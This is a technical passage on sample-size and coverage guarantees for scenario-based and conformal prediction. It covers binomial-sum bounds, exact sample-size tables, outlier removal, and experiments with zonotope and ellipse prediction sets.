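The sum falls with every added point. Once N is far above m/ε, the term for exactly m successes makes up almost all of the sum, and each new point reduces the sum by a fraction of nearly ε. With ε = 0.05, the sum then falls tenfold for every 45 points. The strip is already close to this rate. It needs 374 sales for β = 10⁻⁶ and 522 for β = 10⁻⁹, a difference of 148, compared with 135 at the limiting rate.

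### Outliers in proportion to the data

A forecaster with ten times as many sales will probably want to drop ten times as many outliers. Let m be a fixed share κ of N, with κ below ε. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, give a short proof that, for every a ≥ 1:

B(m; N, ε) ≤ aᵐ(1 − ε + ε/a)ᴺ

Multiplying the ith term of the sum by aᵐ⁻ⁱ does not decrease the sum, because i never exceeds m and the factor is therefore at least 1. Extending the sum from m to N only adds positive terms, and the binomial theorem then gives the right-hand side.

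The bound is smallest at a = ε(1 − κ)/(κ(1 − ε)). Substituting this value gives:

B(κN; N, ε) ≤ exp(−N · D), with D = κ ln(κ/ε) + (1 − κ) ln((1 − κ)/(1 − ε))

D is the relative entropy between κ and ε, a measure of how surprising it would be to observe a frequency κ when the true probability is ε. The sum cannot shrink at a faster exponential rate, because its last term equals exp(−N · D) times the probability of exactly m successes when the success probability is κ. Under that success probability, m is the most likely of the N + 1 possible counts, so its probability is at least 1/(N + 1). The sum therefore lies between exp(−N · D)/(N + 1) and exp(−N · D).

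For ε = 0.05, the rates are:

| Share κ | D | Points for a tenfold fall in β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0513 | 45 |
| 1% | 0.0247 | 93 |
| 2% | 0.0121 | 190 |
| 3% | 0.0049 | 471 |
| 4% | 0.0011 | 2,044 |
| 5% | 0 | no fall |

With one calibrated threshold and 2% of the points dropped, the exact failure probability falls from 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ with 1,000 sales to 2.9 × 10⁻¹² with 2,000. If 4% of the points were dropped, the forecaster would need about ten times as many extra sales to reduce the failure probability by the same factor.

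The failure probability stops decaying with N when κ reaches ε. At κ = ε the expected number of successes is m, so the sum settles near one half, and for κ above ε it tends to 1. The usual conformal rule sets k close to εN for every N, so it never reaches high confidence at its nominal level. With 1,000 sales β was 0.48, and with 100,000 it would still be close to one half.

### Explicit sample sizes

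The rate formula doesn't give N directly, because κ also depends on N. A weaker exponential, known as a Chernoff bound, is easier to solve. For m ≤ εN:

B(m; N, ε) ≤ exp(−(εN − m)²/(2εN))

The proof starts from the inequality of Alamo and colleagues. Since 1 − t ≤ exp(−t) for every t, the right-hand side of that inequality is at most aᵐ · exp(−εN(1 − 1/a)). Taking a = εN/m gives:

B(m; N, ε) ≤ (εN/m)ᵐ · exp(m − εN)

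Setting m = (1 − x)εN, with x between 0 and 1, turns the bound into exp(−εN · [x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]). The expression in brackets equals x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/12 + …, whose terms are all positive, so it is at least x²/2. Replacing x by (εN − m)/(εN) finishes the proof. When m = 0, the claim follows from (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ exp(−εN).

The Chernoff bound is at most β if (εN − m)² ≥ 2εN ln(1/β). Expanding the square turns this condition into:

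εN · (εN − 2m − 2 ln(1/β)) + m² ≥ 0

It certainly holds if the bracket isn't negative, which gives the best-known explicit sample size:

N ≥ (2/ε)(m + ln(1/β))

Alamo and colleagues reduce the constant 2. The inequality aᵐ · exp(−εN(1 − 1/a)) ≤ β holds whenever:

N ≥ (1/ε) · a/(a − 1) · (ln(1/β) + m ln a)

for any a > 1. Setting a to Euler's number e gives N ≥ (1.59/ε)(m + ln(1/β)), where 1.59 is e/(e − 1) rounded up. They also give a formula that is better when m is either very small or very large:

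N ≥ (1/ε)(m + ln(1/β) + √(2m ln(1/β)))

To confirm this, let u = √(2 ln(1/β)/m). At the smallest N the formula allows, εN/m equals 1 + u + u²/2, which is at most eᵘ. The bound (εN/m)ᵐ · exp(m − εN) is then at most exp(mu − mu − mu²/2), which equals β. A larger N only lowers the bound.

The table compares these formulas with the exact minimum for ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶. The "Best a" column shows the general formula's value when minimised numerically over a.

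| m | Exact | Best a | Square-root formula | Constant e/(e − 1) | Constant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 277 | 277 | 438 | 553 |
| 4 | 459 | 504 | 567 | 564 | 713 |
| 20 | 992 | 1,070 | 1,147 | 1,070 | 1,353 |
| 100 | 3,095 | 3,244 | 3,328 | 3,602 | 4,553 |

The formula with constant 2 requires 36% to 105% more data than necessary. The excess persists for large m, because the formula grows like 2m/ε while the exact size grows like m/ε. Engineers still use the formula; for example, *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) uses a version with d in place of d − 1 to choose the number of scenarios, which adds another 2/ε points. For d = 5 in the table's setting, this version gives 753 points, while the exact minimum is 459.

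Alamo and colleagues fitted a band with 32 parameters to simulated data, with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. They used an explicit formula with the constant e/(e − 1), which gave 7,090 points. Solving the binomial sum would have given about 6,620. The extra points only take more computing time when they come from a simulator, but a forecaster who pays for each record has more reason to compute the exact number.

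### How the combinatorial factor grows

If d is fixed, the factor (k + d − 1 choose k) is a polynomial in k of degree d − 1, and the binomial sum, which falls exponentially, soon shrinks faster than this factor grows. Suppose the forecaster fits d = 5 parameters and drops 2% of her sales. When N goes from 1,000 to 10,000, the factor rises from about 10,600 to 70 million, a 6,600-fold increase, while the binomial sum falls by about 48 orders of magnitude.

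Campi and Garatti use this to derive the explicit limit on k given earlier. If k + d − 1 ≤ εN, the factor is at most (εN)ᵈ⁻¹. They multiply (εN)ᵈ⁻¹ by the Chernoff bound, require the product to be at most β, and solve for k. The limit is εN minus an amount that grows more slowly than N, so the share of points the user may drop tends to ε. The gap shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√N. For d = 5, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the user may drop 3.0% of 10,000 points, 4.3% of 100,000 and 4.8% of a million. With a single threshold and β = 10⁻⁹, *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* used this limit to drop 3,231 of 72,347 points, or 4.5%, compared with 0.6% in its experiment with 1,047 points.

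If d grows in proportion to N as well, the factor becomes exponential. Let p = d/(k + d). Apart from slower terms, the factor then grows like:

exp((k + d) · H), with H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

When k = d, H is ln 2, so the factor roughly doubles each time k + d rises by one. If k and d are each 1% of N and ε is 0.05, the binomial sum falls at an exponential rate of 0.0121 per data point, but the factor grows at 0.02 × ln 2 = 0.0139, so their product eventually increases with N. The 2011 theorem of Campi and Garatti gives β = 0.027 for N = 1,000 and k = d = 10. For N = 4,000 and k = d = 40, it gives 1.2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Under the batch rule, which doesn't have this factor, β falls from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.3 × 10⁻²³ over the same increase in N.

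More data per parameter prevents this. The factor is one of the binomial coefficients that add up to 2ᵐ, so it never exceeds 2ᵐ. Replacing β by β/2ᵐ in the formula with constant 2 shows that N ≥ (2/ε)(1.7m + ln(1/β)) is enough even with a free choice of outliers. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari, 2012) gives a looser version with 2m in place of 1.7m. For d = 5, k = 10, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the looser version requires 1,673 points, while the exact minimum is 999. If the factor is known, dividing β by it in the formula of Alamo and colleagues gives a smaller sample size, 1,099 points with the constant e/(e − 1).

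### Exact minimum sample sizes

The next table gives the smallest N for which B(m; N, 0.05) ≤ β. It applies if there are no outliers, if there is only one threshold, or if the user removes points in whole batches. The values for β = 10⁻⁶ with d = 5, 11, 21 and 101 match those that Schildbach and colleagues published.

| m | Cases | β = 10⁻³ | β = 10⁻⁶ | β = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | d = 1, k = 0 | 135 | 270 | 405 |
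| 2 | d = 3, k = 0 | 220 | 374 | 522 |
| 4 | d = 5, k = 0 | 291 | 459 | 616 |
| 10 | d = 11, k = 0; d = 1, k = 10 | 476 | 677 | 856 |
| 14 | d = 5, k = 10 in batches | 590 | 807 | 999 |
| 20 | d = 21, k = 0; d = 1, k = 20; d = 3, k = 18 in batches | 752 | 992 | 1,200 |
| 100 | d = 101, k = 0; d = 1, k = 100 | 2,681 | 3,095 | 3,431 |

In the first row, m = 0 and the sum is (1 − ε)ᴺ, so N must be at least ln(1/β)/ln(1/(1 − ε)).

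If the forecaster wants to choose her outliers freely, the product of the factor and the sum must be at most β:

| d | k | Factor | β = 10⁻³ | β = 10⁻⁶ | β = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 190 | 938 | 1,151 | 1,346 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,001 | 807 | 999 | 1,178 |
| 11 | 10 | 184,756 | 1,151 | 1,345 | 1,530 |

For d = 5 and k = 10 the factor is almost exactly a thousand. The 807 sales that give β = 10⁻³ under free choice would give β = 10⁻⁶ under the batch rule. Free choice is worth the larger β only if choosing her outliers makes the band enough narrower, and the formulas don't predict how much narrower it will be.

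### What each requirement costs

With d = 5 and no outliers, lowering β from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ makes an unlucky calibration set a million times rarer but only about doubles the number of sales needed, from 291 to 616. The increase is small because β enters the explicit formulas only through ln(1/β), which rises by just 2.3 when β falls tenfold.

Many guarantees can therefore hold at once without a large increase in sample size. Suppose the forecaster fits a new five-parameter band to fresh sales every month for ten years and wants 99.9% confidence that all 120 bands reach 95% coverage. She can set β = 0.001/120 for each band, so that the 120 values add up to 0.001. Each band then needs 409 sales instead of 291. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses the same effect in an algorithm that draws new scenarios and tightens its confidence parameter at every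 step. The required number of scenarios grows only slightly.

The number of extra points needed for higher confidence depends somewhat on m, however. Reducing β from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ takes 135 more points when m = 0, 240 when m = 20 and 414 when m = 100. The term √(2m ln(1/β)) in the square-root formula accounts for this increase. With more outliers or parameters, the number of points beyond a fixed threshold fluctuates more, so a small β requires a wider margin.

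Outliers and parameters have a larger effect on the required sample size. When there are already many, each additional one adds about 1/ε points, or 20 when ε = 0.05, because it takes that many new points to raise the expected number of violations by one. The first few add more. At β = 10⁻⁶, going from m = 0 to m = 2 takes 52 points per parameter, and going from 20 to 100 takes 26. Under free choice, the growth of the factor increases the required sample size further.

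The target coverage affects the required sample size N the most, since N is nearly proportional to 1/ε. For d = 5 and β = 10⁻⁶, Schildbach and colleagues give 84 points for 75% coverage, 225 for 90%, 459 for 95% and 2,334 for 99%. A forecaster who raises her target from 95% to 99% therefore needs about five times as many sales, a far larger increase than she would need to raise her confidence a millionfold.

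Lam and Qian (2019), in *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty*, describe the linear growth with d as a feature of the basic scenario approach and list later work that weakens it through regularisation, validation data or closer limits on the number of support points. Schildbach and colleagues offer one such method for problems where each constraint involves only a few variables. Their example is the smallest box around points in ten dimensions, which has 21 variables in their formulation. For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the ordinary theorem requires 992 points. Treating each of the ten coordinates as a separate constraint with two variables reduces this to 374.

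With 992 points, the whole box is guaranteed to cover at least 95% of new points, whereas 374 points guarantee only that each coordinate lies in its own range at least 95% of the time. Different points may miss in different coordinates, so the whole box might cover only 50%. Allowing each coordinate a violation probability of only 0.5% would guarantee 95% for the whole box, but it would take 3,815 points, nearly four times as many as the ordinary theorem requires. The smaller sample therefore helps only users who care about each coordinate separately, such as a manufacturer with a different tolerance for each dimension of a part.

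### Solving for N, k or ε

Nobody needs to add up the terms of the binomial sum by hand. It equals a regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function in statistical software:

B(m; N, ε) = 1 − I(ε; m + 1, N − m)

I(ε; a, b) is the probability that a Beta(a, b) variable is at most ε. The left-hand side decreases as N or ε increases and increases with m, so bisection can solve for any one of them. To account for a free choice of outliers, the user multiplies the sum by the factor.

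**Solving for N.** To find N by bisection, the user starts with one value that is too small and one that is large enough, tests the midpoint, and replaces whichever end it matches. An explicit formula gives the upper end. For d = 5, k = 0, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the search can start between 4 and 713. At the midpoint, 358, the sum is 7 × 10⁻⁵, which is too large, so the answer is above 358. At 535 the sum is 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the answer is at most 535. The search reaches 459 in at most ten steps. Schildbach and colleagues recommend this kind of numerical search, starting from the explicit formula, as the most accurate way to find N. Under free choice, the same search works with β divided by the factor, because the factor doesn't depend on N. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) also finds N by bisection, but replaces the general bound with an estimated distribution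 of the violation probability for a particular problem.

Solving for ε tells a forecaster with a fixed number of records what coverage she can claim. Without the factor, the smallest valid ε is the (1 − β) quantile of the Beta(k + d, N − k − d + 1) distribution, which most statistical packages compute with a single command. For N = 1,000, d = 5, k = 10 and β = 0.001, ε is 3.0%, which gives the 97.0% coverage under batch removal. Under free choice, the factor is 1,001, so she uses the (1 − β/1,001) quantile instead, and ε rises to 4.1%.

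**Solving for k.** The factor and the sum both increase with k, so their product does too. Bisection over whole numbers therefore finds the largest permissible k. Under the batch rule, the user rounds this k down to a multiple of d.

Very small values of β can cause a rounding error. Double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to 1, so a quantile command with that argument returns ε = 1, a guaranteed coverage of only zero. Under free choice, this can happen at larger values of β, because β is first divided by the factor. With d = 11, k = 10 and β = 10⁻¹², the result of the division is 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Most packages have a version of the command that takes the upper-tail probability directly, which avoids the problem.

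Bisection also works for guarantees whose equations no standard quantile command can solve. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) presents a software toolbox that computes bounds on the violation probability from the number of data points that turn out to determine the solution. The toolbox finds each bound to within 10⁻¹⁰ by using bisection to solve an equation containing several incomplete beta functions. Since every step halves an interval no longer than 1, this takes at most 34 steps. The optimisation and the search for the determining points require far more computation.

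## What extra parameters gain and cost in experiments

Under the batch rule, the failure probability depends on k and d only through their sum, so adding a parameter means allowing one fewer outlier for the same guarantee. With N = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001, k + d can be at most 30. An extra parameter is worth adding only if it shrinks the prediction set more than allowing one more outlier would. Whether it does depends on the shape of the errors, which the formulas don't describe, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Most of this evidence concerns predictions with several outputs, whose errors can be correlated.

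### Several outputs: separate thresholds or one program

Suppose the forecaster now predicts a house's monthly rent as well as its price, with a fixed formula for each. She wants a rectangle that contains the true price and rent for 95% of new houses, so she needs one half-width for the price and another for the rent.

One way is to calibrate each half-width separately and add up the risks, which Calafiore states as a modular rule. Suppose that set j has a violation probability of at most εⱼ, except with probability βⱼ over the calibration data. Then, with confidence at least 1 − Σβⱼ, a new point falls outside at least one of the sets with probability at most Σεⱼ. The proof uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. It applies the bound once to the calibration data, which could give any of the sets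 a violation probability above its εⱼ, and once to the new point, which could fall outside any of the sets. The outputs don't have to be independent.

If the forecaster splits both risks equally, each threshold needs ε = 0.025 and β = 0.0005. The binomial sum then lets her drop the nine largest errors from each list.

She could instead fit both half-widths in one scenario program with d = 2. The budget of 30 allows 28 outliers after the two parameters are counted, and the batch rule removes them in 14 rounds. Each round removes the sale with the largest remaining price error and the sale with the largest remaining rent error. This removes at least the 14 largest errors on each list, compared with nine under the modular rule. If the errors were normal, both half-widths would be about 6% shorter.

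The modular rule does worse because it needs a separate safety margin for each list. At a violation probability of 2.5%, the forecaster expects 25 of the 1,000 errors on a list to lie beyond the threshold, but for high confidence she can allow only nine, a margin of 16. The margins for the two lists add up to 32 points. For the rectangle, she expects 50 points outside and can set k + d − 1 to 29, a margin of only 21.

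The union bound also counts a house twice if both its price and its rent fall outside their intervals. *Conformal prediction regions for dependent censored lifetimes* shows that the bound is exact only when such joint misses have probability zero, and that the gain from joint calibration grows with the dependence between the outputs.

The forecaster can instead calibrate one threshold on the larger of the two errors, which gives d = 1 and allows 29 outliers. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) points out that this makes the set too large when the outputs have different scales. For example, a rectangle that extends €30,000 either way in price would also extend €30,000 either way in monthly rent. She can rescale the errors first, but she has to choose the scales without using the calibration data. The program with two half-widths finds the scales itself but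 needs one more parameter.

Calafiore tested the modular rule on a simulated control system. A linear model predicts the system's output over the next four time steps, and he used 120 independent runs to set a separate error margin for each step. He compared three ways of dividing a total ε of 0.22 among the steps and repeated each calibration 1,000 times. He then used the margins in a planning problem in which a controller picks the largest constant input that keeps the predicted output plus its margin below a limit.

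| Runs dropped at steps 1–4 | Guaranteed confidence | Mean chance of leaving the margins | Mean input | Mean chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 92.6% | 6.2% | 0.349 | 1.7% |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 91.0% | 6.1% | 0.333 | 1.2% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 92.6% | 6.3% | 0.237 | 0.25% |

The guarantee allows a violation probability of 22%, but the measured mean is about 6%, and the worst 1% of calibrations have violation probabilities of about 13% or more. Most of the gap comes from the safety margins, since by the Beta law the mean violation probabilities of the four steps add up to 10/121, or 8.3%, in every row. The measured mean is lower than this sum because a run that falls outside the prediction set at one step can also do so at the next, and the sum counts that run twice.

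A joint program with four half-widths would do better than the modular rule at the same ε and a confidence of 92.6%. With its budget of 20 points, it could drop 16 runs in four rounds, which removes at least the four largest errors at every step, while the modular rule never drops more than three. Calafiore compared his margins with a single threshold on the largest of the four errors. The single threshold gave a slightly tighter band, with the same width at every step.

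The modular rule does let an engineer choose how cautious to be at each step. The first and last rows of the table have the same guarantee, but narrow margins at the later steps allow a larger input, while wide ones make a breach of the limit about seven times rarer. If the errors at different steps are known to be independent, the probabilities can be multiplied instead of added. This lowers the bound for the equal split only from 22% to 20.3%, and prediction errors over successive steps are rarely independent.

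### Zonotopes fitted around a neural network

A rectangle can't adapt its shape to correlated errors. If houses on sought-after streets tend to have both a higher price and a higher rent than predicted, a house will rarely have one value far above its prediction and the other far below, but the rectangle still includes the corners that cover those combinations.

Zono-conformal prediction replaces the rectangle with a zonotope. A zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ is the set of all points

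c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₚgₚ, with every λ between −1 and 1

Two generators along the axes give a rectangle. A third generator along the diagonal turns it into a hexagon that is longer in the direction where both outputs err together.

Lützow and colleagues build these sets around a trained neural network f. They add one uncertain quantity to each output and others to some of the constants in the hidden layers. For small changes u in these quantities, the output is approximately f(x) + D(x)u, where the matrix D(x) contains the outputs' sensitivities to them at input x. The jth quantity may vary between −αⱼ and αⱼ, so the possible outputs form a zonotope centred on f(x). Its shape changes with the input because D(x) does.

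Calibration fits the ranges α with a linear program:

minimise the size of the sets over α ≥ 0, subject to: for each calibration point i there is a vector bᵢ with |bᵢ| ≤ α and yᵢ − f(xᵢ) = D(xᵢ)bᵢ

The inequality applies to each entry. The vector bᵢ shows how the uncertain quantities could have produced the observed error. It is an auxiliary variable, so only the ranges in α count towards d. The guarantee applies to the set computed from the approximation, so a poor approximation can make the set larger but can't invalidate the guarantee.

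The exact volume of a zonotope isn't a convex function of α. Lützow and colleagues therefore minimise the total width of the set along the original axes and the axes of ten random rotations. In their tests, adding the rotations reduced the volume by up to about a third compared with using the original axes alone.

### Guaranteed coverage with 15 parameters instead of two

Lützow and colleagues compared the method on ten regression tasks and four classification tasks. For each task, they trained 30 neural networks and used at most 10,000 data points, with 75% for training, 10% for calibration and 15% for testing. Each set could leave out between zero and five outliers, which they selected by greedy search.

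The uncertain quantities were one per output plus a random tenth of the constants in the hidden layers. For a typical task with two outputs, d is 15. The main comparison was with boxes that have one threshold per output, for which Lützow and colleagues set d to the number of outputs. If a box drops one point per output, they count k as the number of outputs too. They then used the 2011 theorem for freely chosen outliers to compute the smallest ε that holds with 90% confidence:

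| Task | Boxes, 0 outliers | Zonotopes, 0 | Boxes, 1 per output | Zonotopes, 1 | Boxes, 5 per output | Zonotopes, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks with N = 1,000, 2 outputs, d = 15 | 0.0039 | 0.0201 | 0.0083 | 0.0274 | 0.0216 | 0.0447 |
| Photovoltaic: N ≈ 864, 4 outputs, d = 42 | 0.0077 | 0.0581 | 0.0207 | 0.0729 | 0.0544 | 0.1040 |
| RF1: N ≈ 900, 8 outputs, d = 21 | 0.0130 | 0.0299 | 0.0421 | 0.0397 | 0.1088 | 0.0619 |
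| Energy: N ≈ 77, 2 outputs, d = 15 | 0.0496 | 0.2508 | 0.1048 | 0.3291 | 0.2622 | 0.4928 |

With 1,000 points and no outliers, the 13 extra parameters reduce the guaranteed coverage from 99.6% to 98.0%. Many users would accept that for a smaller set. The Energy task, on the energy performance of residential buildings, has only 768 data points, so about 77 are available for calibration. With about five points for each parameter, the zonotopes have a guaranteed coverage of 75%, compared with 95% for the boxes.

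### Why the order reverses for eight outputs

The boxes have the stronger guarantee in almost every comparison. One exception is the RF1 task with one outlier, where ε is 0.0421 for the boxes and 0.0397 for the zonotopes.

The reversal comes from the combinatorial factor, not the number of parameters. The box has d = 8 and drops one point for each of its eight outputs, so k = 8 and k + d = 16. The zonotope has d = 21 and k = 1, so k + d = 22, and its binomial sum is larger. But its combinatorial factor is only (21 choose 1) = 21, compared with (15 choose 8) = 6,435 for the box.

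The boxes don't need that factor, because their outliers aren't chosen freely. Each threshold drops the largest errors for its output. One round of the batch rule also removes the largest error for each output, so its box lies inside the one from separate thresholds or coincides with it. If the errors have a continuous distribution, the box from separate thresholds therefore has the same guarantee, β = B(15; 900, ε), because it covers at least as much. At 90% confidence, ε falls from 0.042 to 0.024, which puts the boxes ahead again. With five outliers per output, ε falls from 0.109 to 0.063, almost the same as for the zonotopes.

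The modular rule would give these boxes a weaker guarantee than the joint formula. With no outliers, each of the eight thresholds needs β = 0.0125, and the eight values of ε add up to 0.039, three times the 0.013 in the table.

### Measured sizes and coverage

On the test data, the zonotopes were smaller overall than the boxes, and Lützow and colleagues describe the coverage as comparable. The zonotopes reduced size most where the outputs were strongly correlated. The clearest real examples were Energy and Photovoltaic. In Photovoltaic, the network predicts the next four hours of power from a solar installation. Hours that are sunnier than expected often come in a row, so a set that follows this pattern can leave out large parts of the box.

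On two other tasks, one synthetic and one about blog posts, the zonotopes were almost boxes, and the extra parameters helped very little. Lützow and colleagues suggest that the randomly chosen quantities didn't reproduce the correlations in these data. Each extra parameter therefore lowers the guaranteed coverage whether or not it is useful.

Another version tested has the same uncertain quantities but reports only the smallest box around each zonotope. It has the same d and guarantee, but its sets were larger. This shows that the shape of the set affects its size, apart from how the set adapts to the input.

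The comparison with separate thresholds is harder to interpret, because it gives both methods the same number of outliers per set or output, not the same guarantee. For the tasks with 1,000 points, a zonotope with no outliers has ε = 0.0201. Under the formula without the factor, a box with the same guaranteed coverage could drop six points per output, which would make the box smaller and reduce the zonotope's size advantage. The measured coverage also suggests that the comparison favors the zonotopes. It was particularly low for Energy, which Lützow and colleagues attribute to the small calibration set. In the classification tasks, where the prediction set is a list of possible classes, the zonotopes gave shorter lists at slightly lower coverage.

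Adding more uncertain quantities made the sets smaller on the calibration data and the computation slower. The experiments treated at most a tenth of the hidden-layer constants as uncertain, because a larger d weakens the guarantee. Lützow and colleagues also tried choosing the quantities systematically, so that their effects on the calibration inputs differed as much as possible. This weakens the guarantee because it uses the calibration data before calibration, and it gave larger sets than random selection.

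### Fitting shape and size on the same data

Multi-variable conformal prediction (Lützow, Garatti and colleagues, due to appear at NeurIPS in December 2026) generalises this idea from zonotopes to other shapes. It addresses a problem with split conformal prediction, where a single threshold can set the size of an ellipse but not its shape. To find the shape, the user has to reserve some of the calibration data, which leaves fewer points for setting the threshold.

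The constraint-removal version avoids the split. The user chooses a family of sets with d parameters, such as all ellipses centred on the prediction, and an objective, such as the logarithm of the area. For each data point, the parameter values whose sets contain that point must form a convex set. The procedure sets k to the largest multiple of d for which B(k + d − 1; N, ε) ≤ β, then removes k points by the batch rule.

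With one parameter, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. Users who want only an average guarantee can choose the largest k for which (k + d)/(N + 1) is at most their target.

For the average guarantee, Lützow and colleagues prove that a box fitted this way always lies inside or coincides with the usual box with separate thresholds. The usual box uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate equally among the outputs. *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization* (2025) calls the resulting sets overly conservative.

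The forecaster's rectangle illustrates the proof. With N = 1,000 and an average target of 95%, the Bonferroni correction allows each output an error rate of 2.5%, so she drops the 24 largest errors from each list. The joint program runs for 24 rounds and removes at least the same houses. Suppose one house has the largest price error and the second-largest rent error. With separate thresholds, it counts as one of the 24 on both lists. The joint program removes it in the first round for its price error, along with the house that has the largest rent error. The second round can then remove the house with the third-largest rent error, and the program stays one place further down the rent list than the separate threshold.

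There is no such gain if one house tops both lists. The program then has only one support point, and the sale the batch rule adds to fill the batch usually lies well inside the rectangle. If price and rent errors always had the same ranking, this would happen in every round and the two rectangles would be almost identical. The batch rule can therefore fail to exploit strong dependence between outputs, even though that is where there is most room to improve on the union bound.

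### Predicting where a car will be

The main experiment predicts the position of a simulated car at an intersection, up to five seconds ahead, using a simple formula that extrapolates the car's current speed and turning rate. The car turns left, turns right or goes straight with equal probability. Lützow and colleagues drew 2,000 calibration points, set ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, and measured the coverage on 10,000 new points. They repeated this 500 times.

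They compared a circle, an ellipse whose three parameters the joint program fits to all 2,000 points, and two ellipses that split the data between shape and threshold. For predictions three seconds ahead, the results were:

| Set | Points for the threshold | Points dropped | Mean coverage | Mean area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2,000 | 56 | 97.1–97.4% | largest of the four |
| Ellipse, joint program | 2,000 | 54 | 97.1–97.4% | 5.64 |
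| Ellipse, half the data for shape | 1,000 | 20 | 97.9% | 6.82 |
| Ellipse, three quarters for shape | 500 | 5 | 98.8% | 7.55 |

All the sets reached 95% coverage in every run, and the lowest measured value was 95.4%. The joint ellipse was 17% smaller than the ellipse that used half the data for its shape and 25% smaller than the one that used three quarters.

The first two rows have almost the same coverage because both use k + d = 57, the largest value allowed for N = 2,000. The circle has one parameter and drops 56 points. The ellipse has three parameters and drops 54 points in 18 batches of three, and it loses nothing to rounding because 57 is a multiple of 3. Both methods therefore have β = B(56; 2000, 0.05) = 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ and the same theoretical coverage law, Beta(1944, 57), with a mean of 97.2% and a standard deviation of 0.37 percentage points. This law is exact for the circle, but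 the ellipse's coverage can be somewhat higher.

In this experiment, the two extra parameters therefore reduce the 56 allowed outliers by only two. Reserving data for the shape lowers the allowance far more. With 500 points left for the threshold, the user may drop only 1% of them, compared with 2.8% of 2,000. Coverage also varies more between calibrations when the data are split, with a standard deviation of 0.45 to 0.53 percentage points, compared with 0.36 to 0.42 for the methods that used all the data.

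The advantage of the joint program grows as the required confidence rises. At β = 0.1, the mean area was 5.20 for the joint ellipse and 6.16 for the split ellipse with 500 threshold points. At β = 10⁻⁹, the areas were 5.89 and 9.74. The split ellipse could then drop only one point, which made it larger than the plain circle, whose area was 8.03. A stricter coverage target has a similar effect. At ε = 0.02 and β = 10⁻⁶, 500 threshold points are too few for any guarantee, and with 1,000 the split ellipse was slightly larger than the circle.

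The runs at β = 0.1 also directly check the confidence. Between 9% and 12% of the runs with a single threshold fell below 95% coverage, close to the exact law's prediction. With the joint ellipse, 3.6% of runs did, less than the 8% its formula allowed. The experiment can't check β = 10⁻⁶ this way because that would take millions of runs.

When Lützow and colleagues targeted only an average coverage of 95%, the joint ellipse was still the smallest of the single shapes, with an area of 5.08 compared with 5.85 for the ellipse that used half the data for its shape. At the three average targets they tried, on the car data and a second data set, 17% to 31% of the joint program's runs fell below the target, as did 43% to 51% of runs for the methods with one threshold.

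The second data set, CASP, has two outputs and a few very large errors. At ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the joint ellipse had a mean area of 0.079, compared with 0.123 for the ellipse whose shape was fitted on half the data. The joint ellipse was smaller by a similar or larger ratio at the other coverage targets.

### A better family of shapes

Three seconds ahead, the prediction errors form three clusters, one for each direction the car can take. A single ellipse has to cover the empty space between them. A union of three ellipses avoids this, but its parameters don't satisfy the convexity condition, so the constraint-removal version can't fit it.

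Lützow and colleagues instead used their relaxation version, which penalises points outside the set rather than removing them. They fitted 15 parameters, with two for each ellipse's centre and three for its shape. The mean area was 2.76, about half that of the best single ellipse. Their theorem doesn't cover the adaptive search they used to choose the penalty, so its guarantee is unproven, although the search met the target in every run at β = 10⁻⁶.

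A union of three ellipses with a single threshold did almost as well. Lützow and colleagues fitted the three shapes to half of the data and calibrated one threshold on the other half, which gave a mean area of 2.79 with a proven guarantee. Calibration took less than 10 milliseconds, while the adaptive search typically took 26 to 59 seconds. At β = 0.1 the split version had the smaller area, 2.21 compared with 2.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing a family that matches the three directions, and very little from fitting all 15 parameters jointly.

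The split version was less reliable for predictions 0.2 seconds ahead, where the errors form a single cluster. Looking for three clusters produced a few degenerate sets, which raised the mean area to 628 (in rescaled units), compared with 43 for the joint fit.

The penalty grows with a point's distance from the set, so points with very large errors pull the set towards them. On the CASP data, a single ellipse fitted with the penalty had an area of 0.118, compared with 0.079 for the version that removes such points.

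### Where the joint program becomes conservative

An ellipsoid in n dimensions has n(n + 1)/2 shape parameters, so d grows quickly with the number of outputs. Lützow and colleagues tested the effect on a supply-chain data set, again with N = 2,000, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶:

| Outputs | d | Points dropped | Mean coverage if fully supported | Measured mean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 54 | 97.2% | 97.3% |
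| 4 | 10 | 40 | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| 6 | 21 | 21 | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| 8 | 36 | 0 | 98.2% | 99.2% |

The budget is still 57 points, but the method can use it only in multiples of d. With eight outputs, the first fit takes 36 points and the remaining 21 are too few for another batch, so the method can't drop any outliers. This rounding raises the fourth column from 97.2% to 98.2%.

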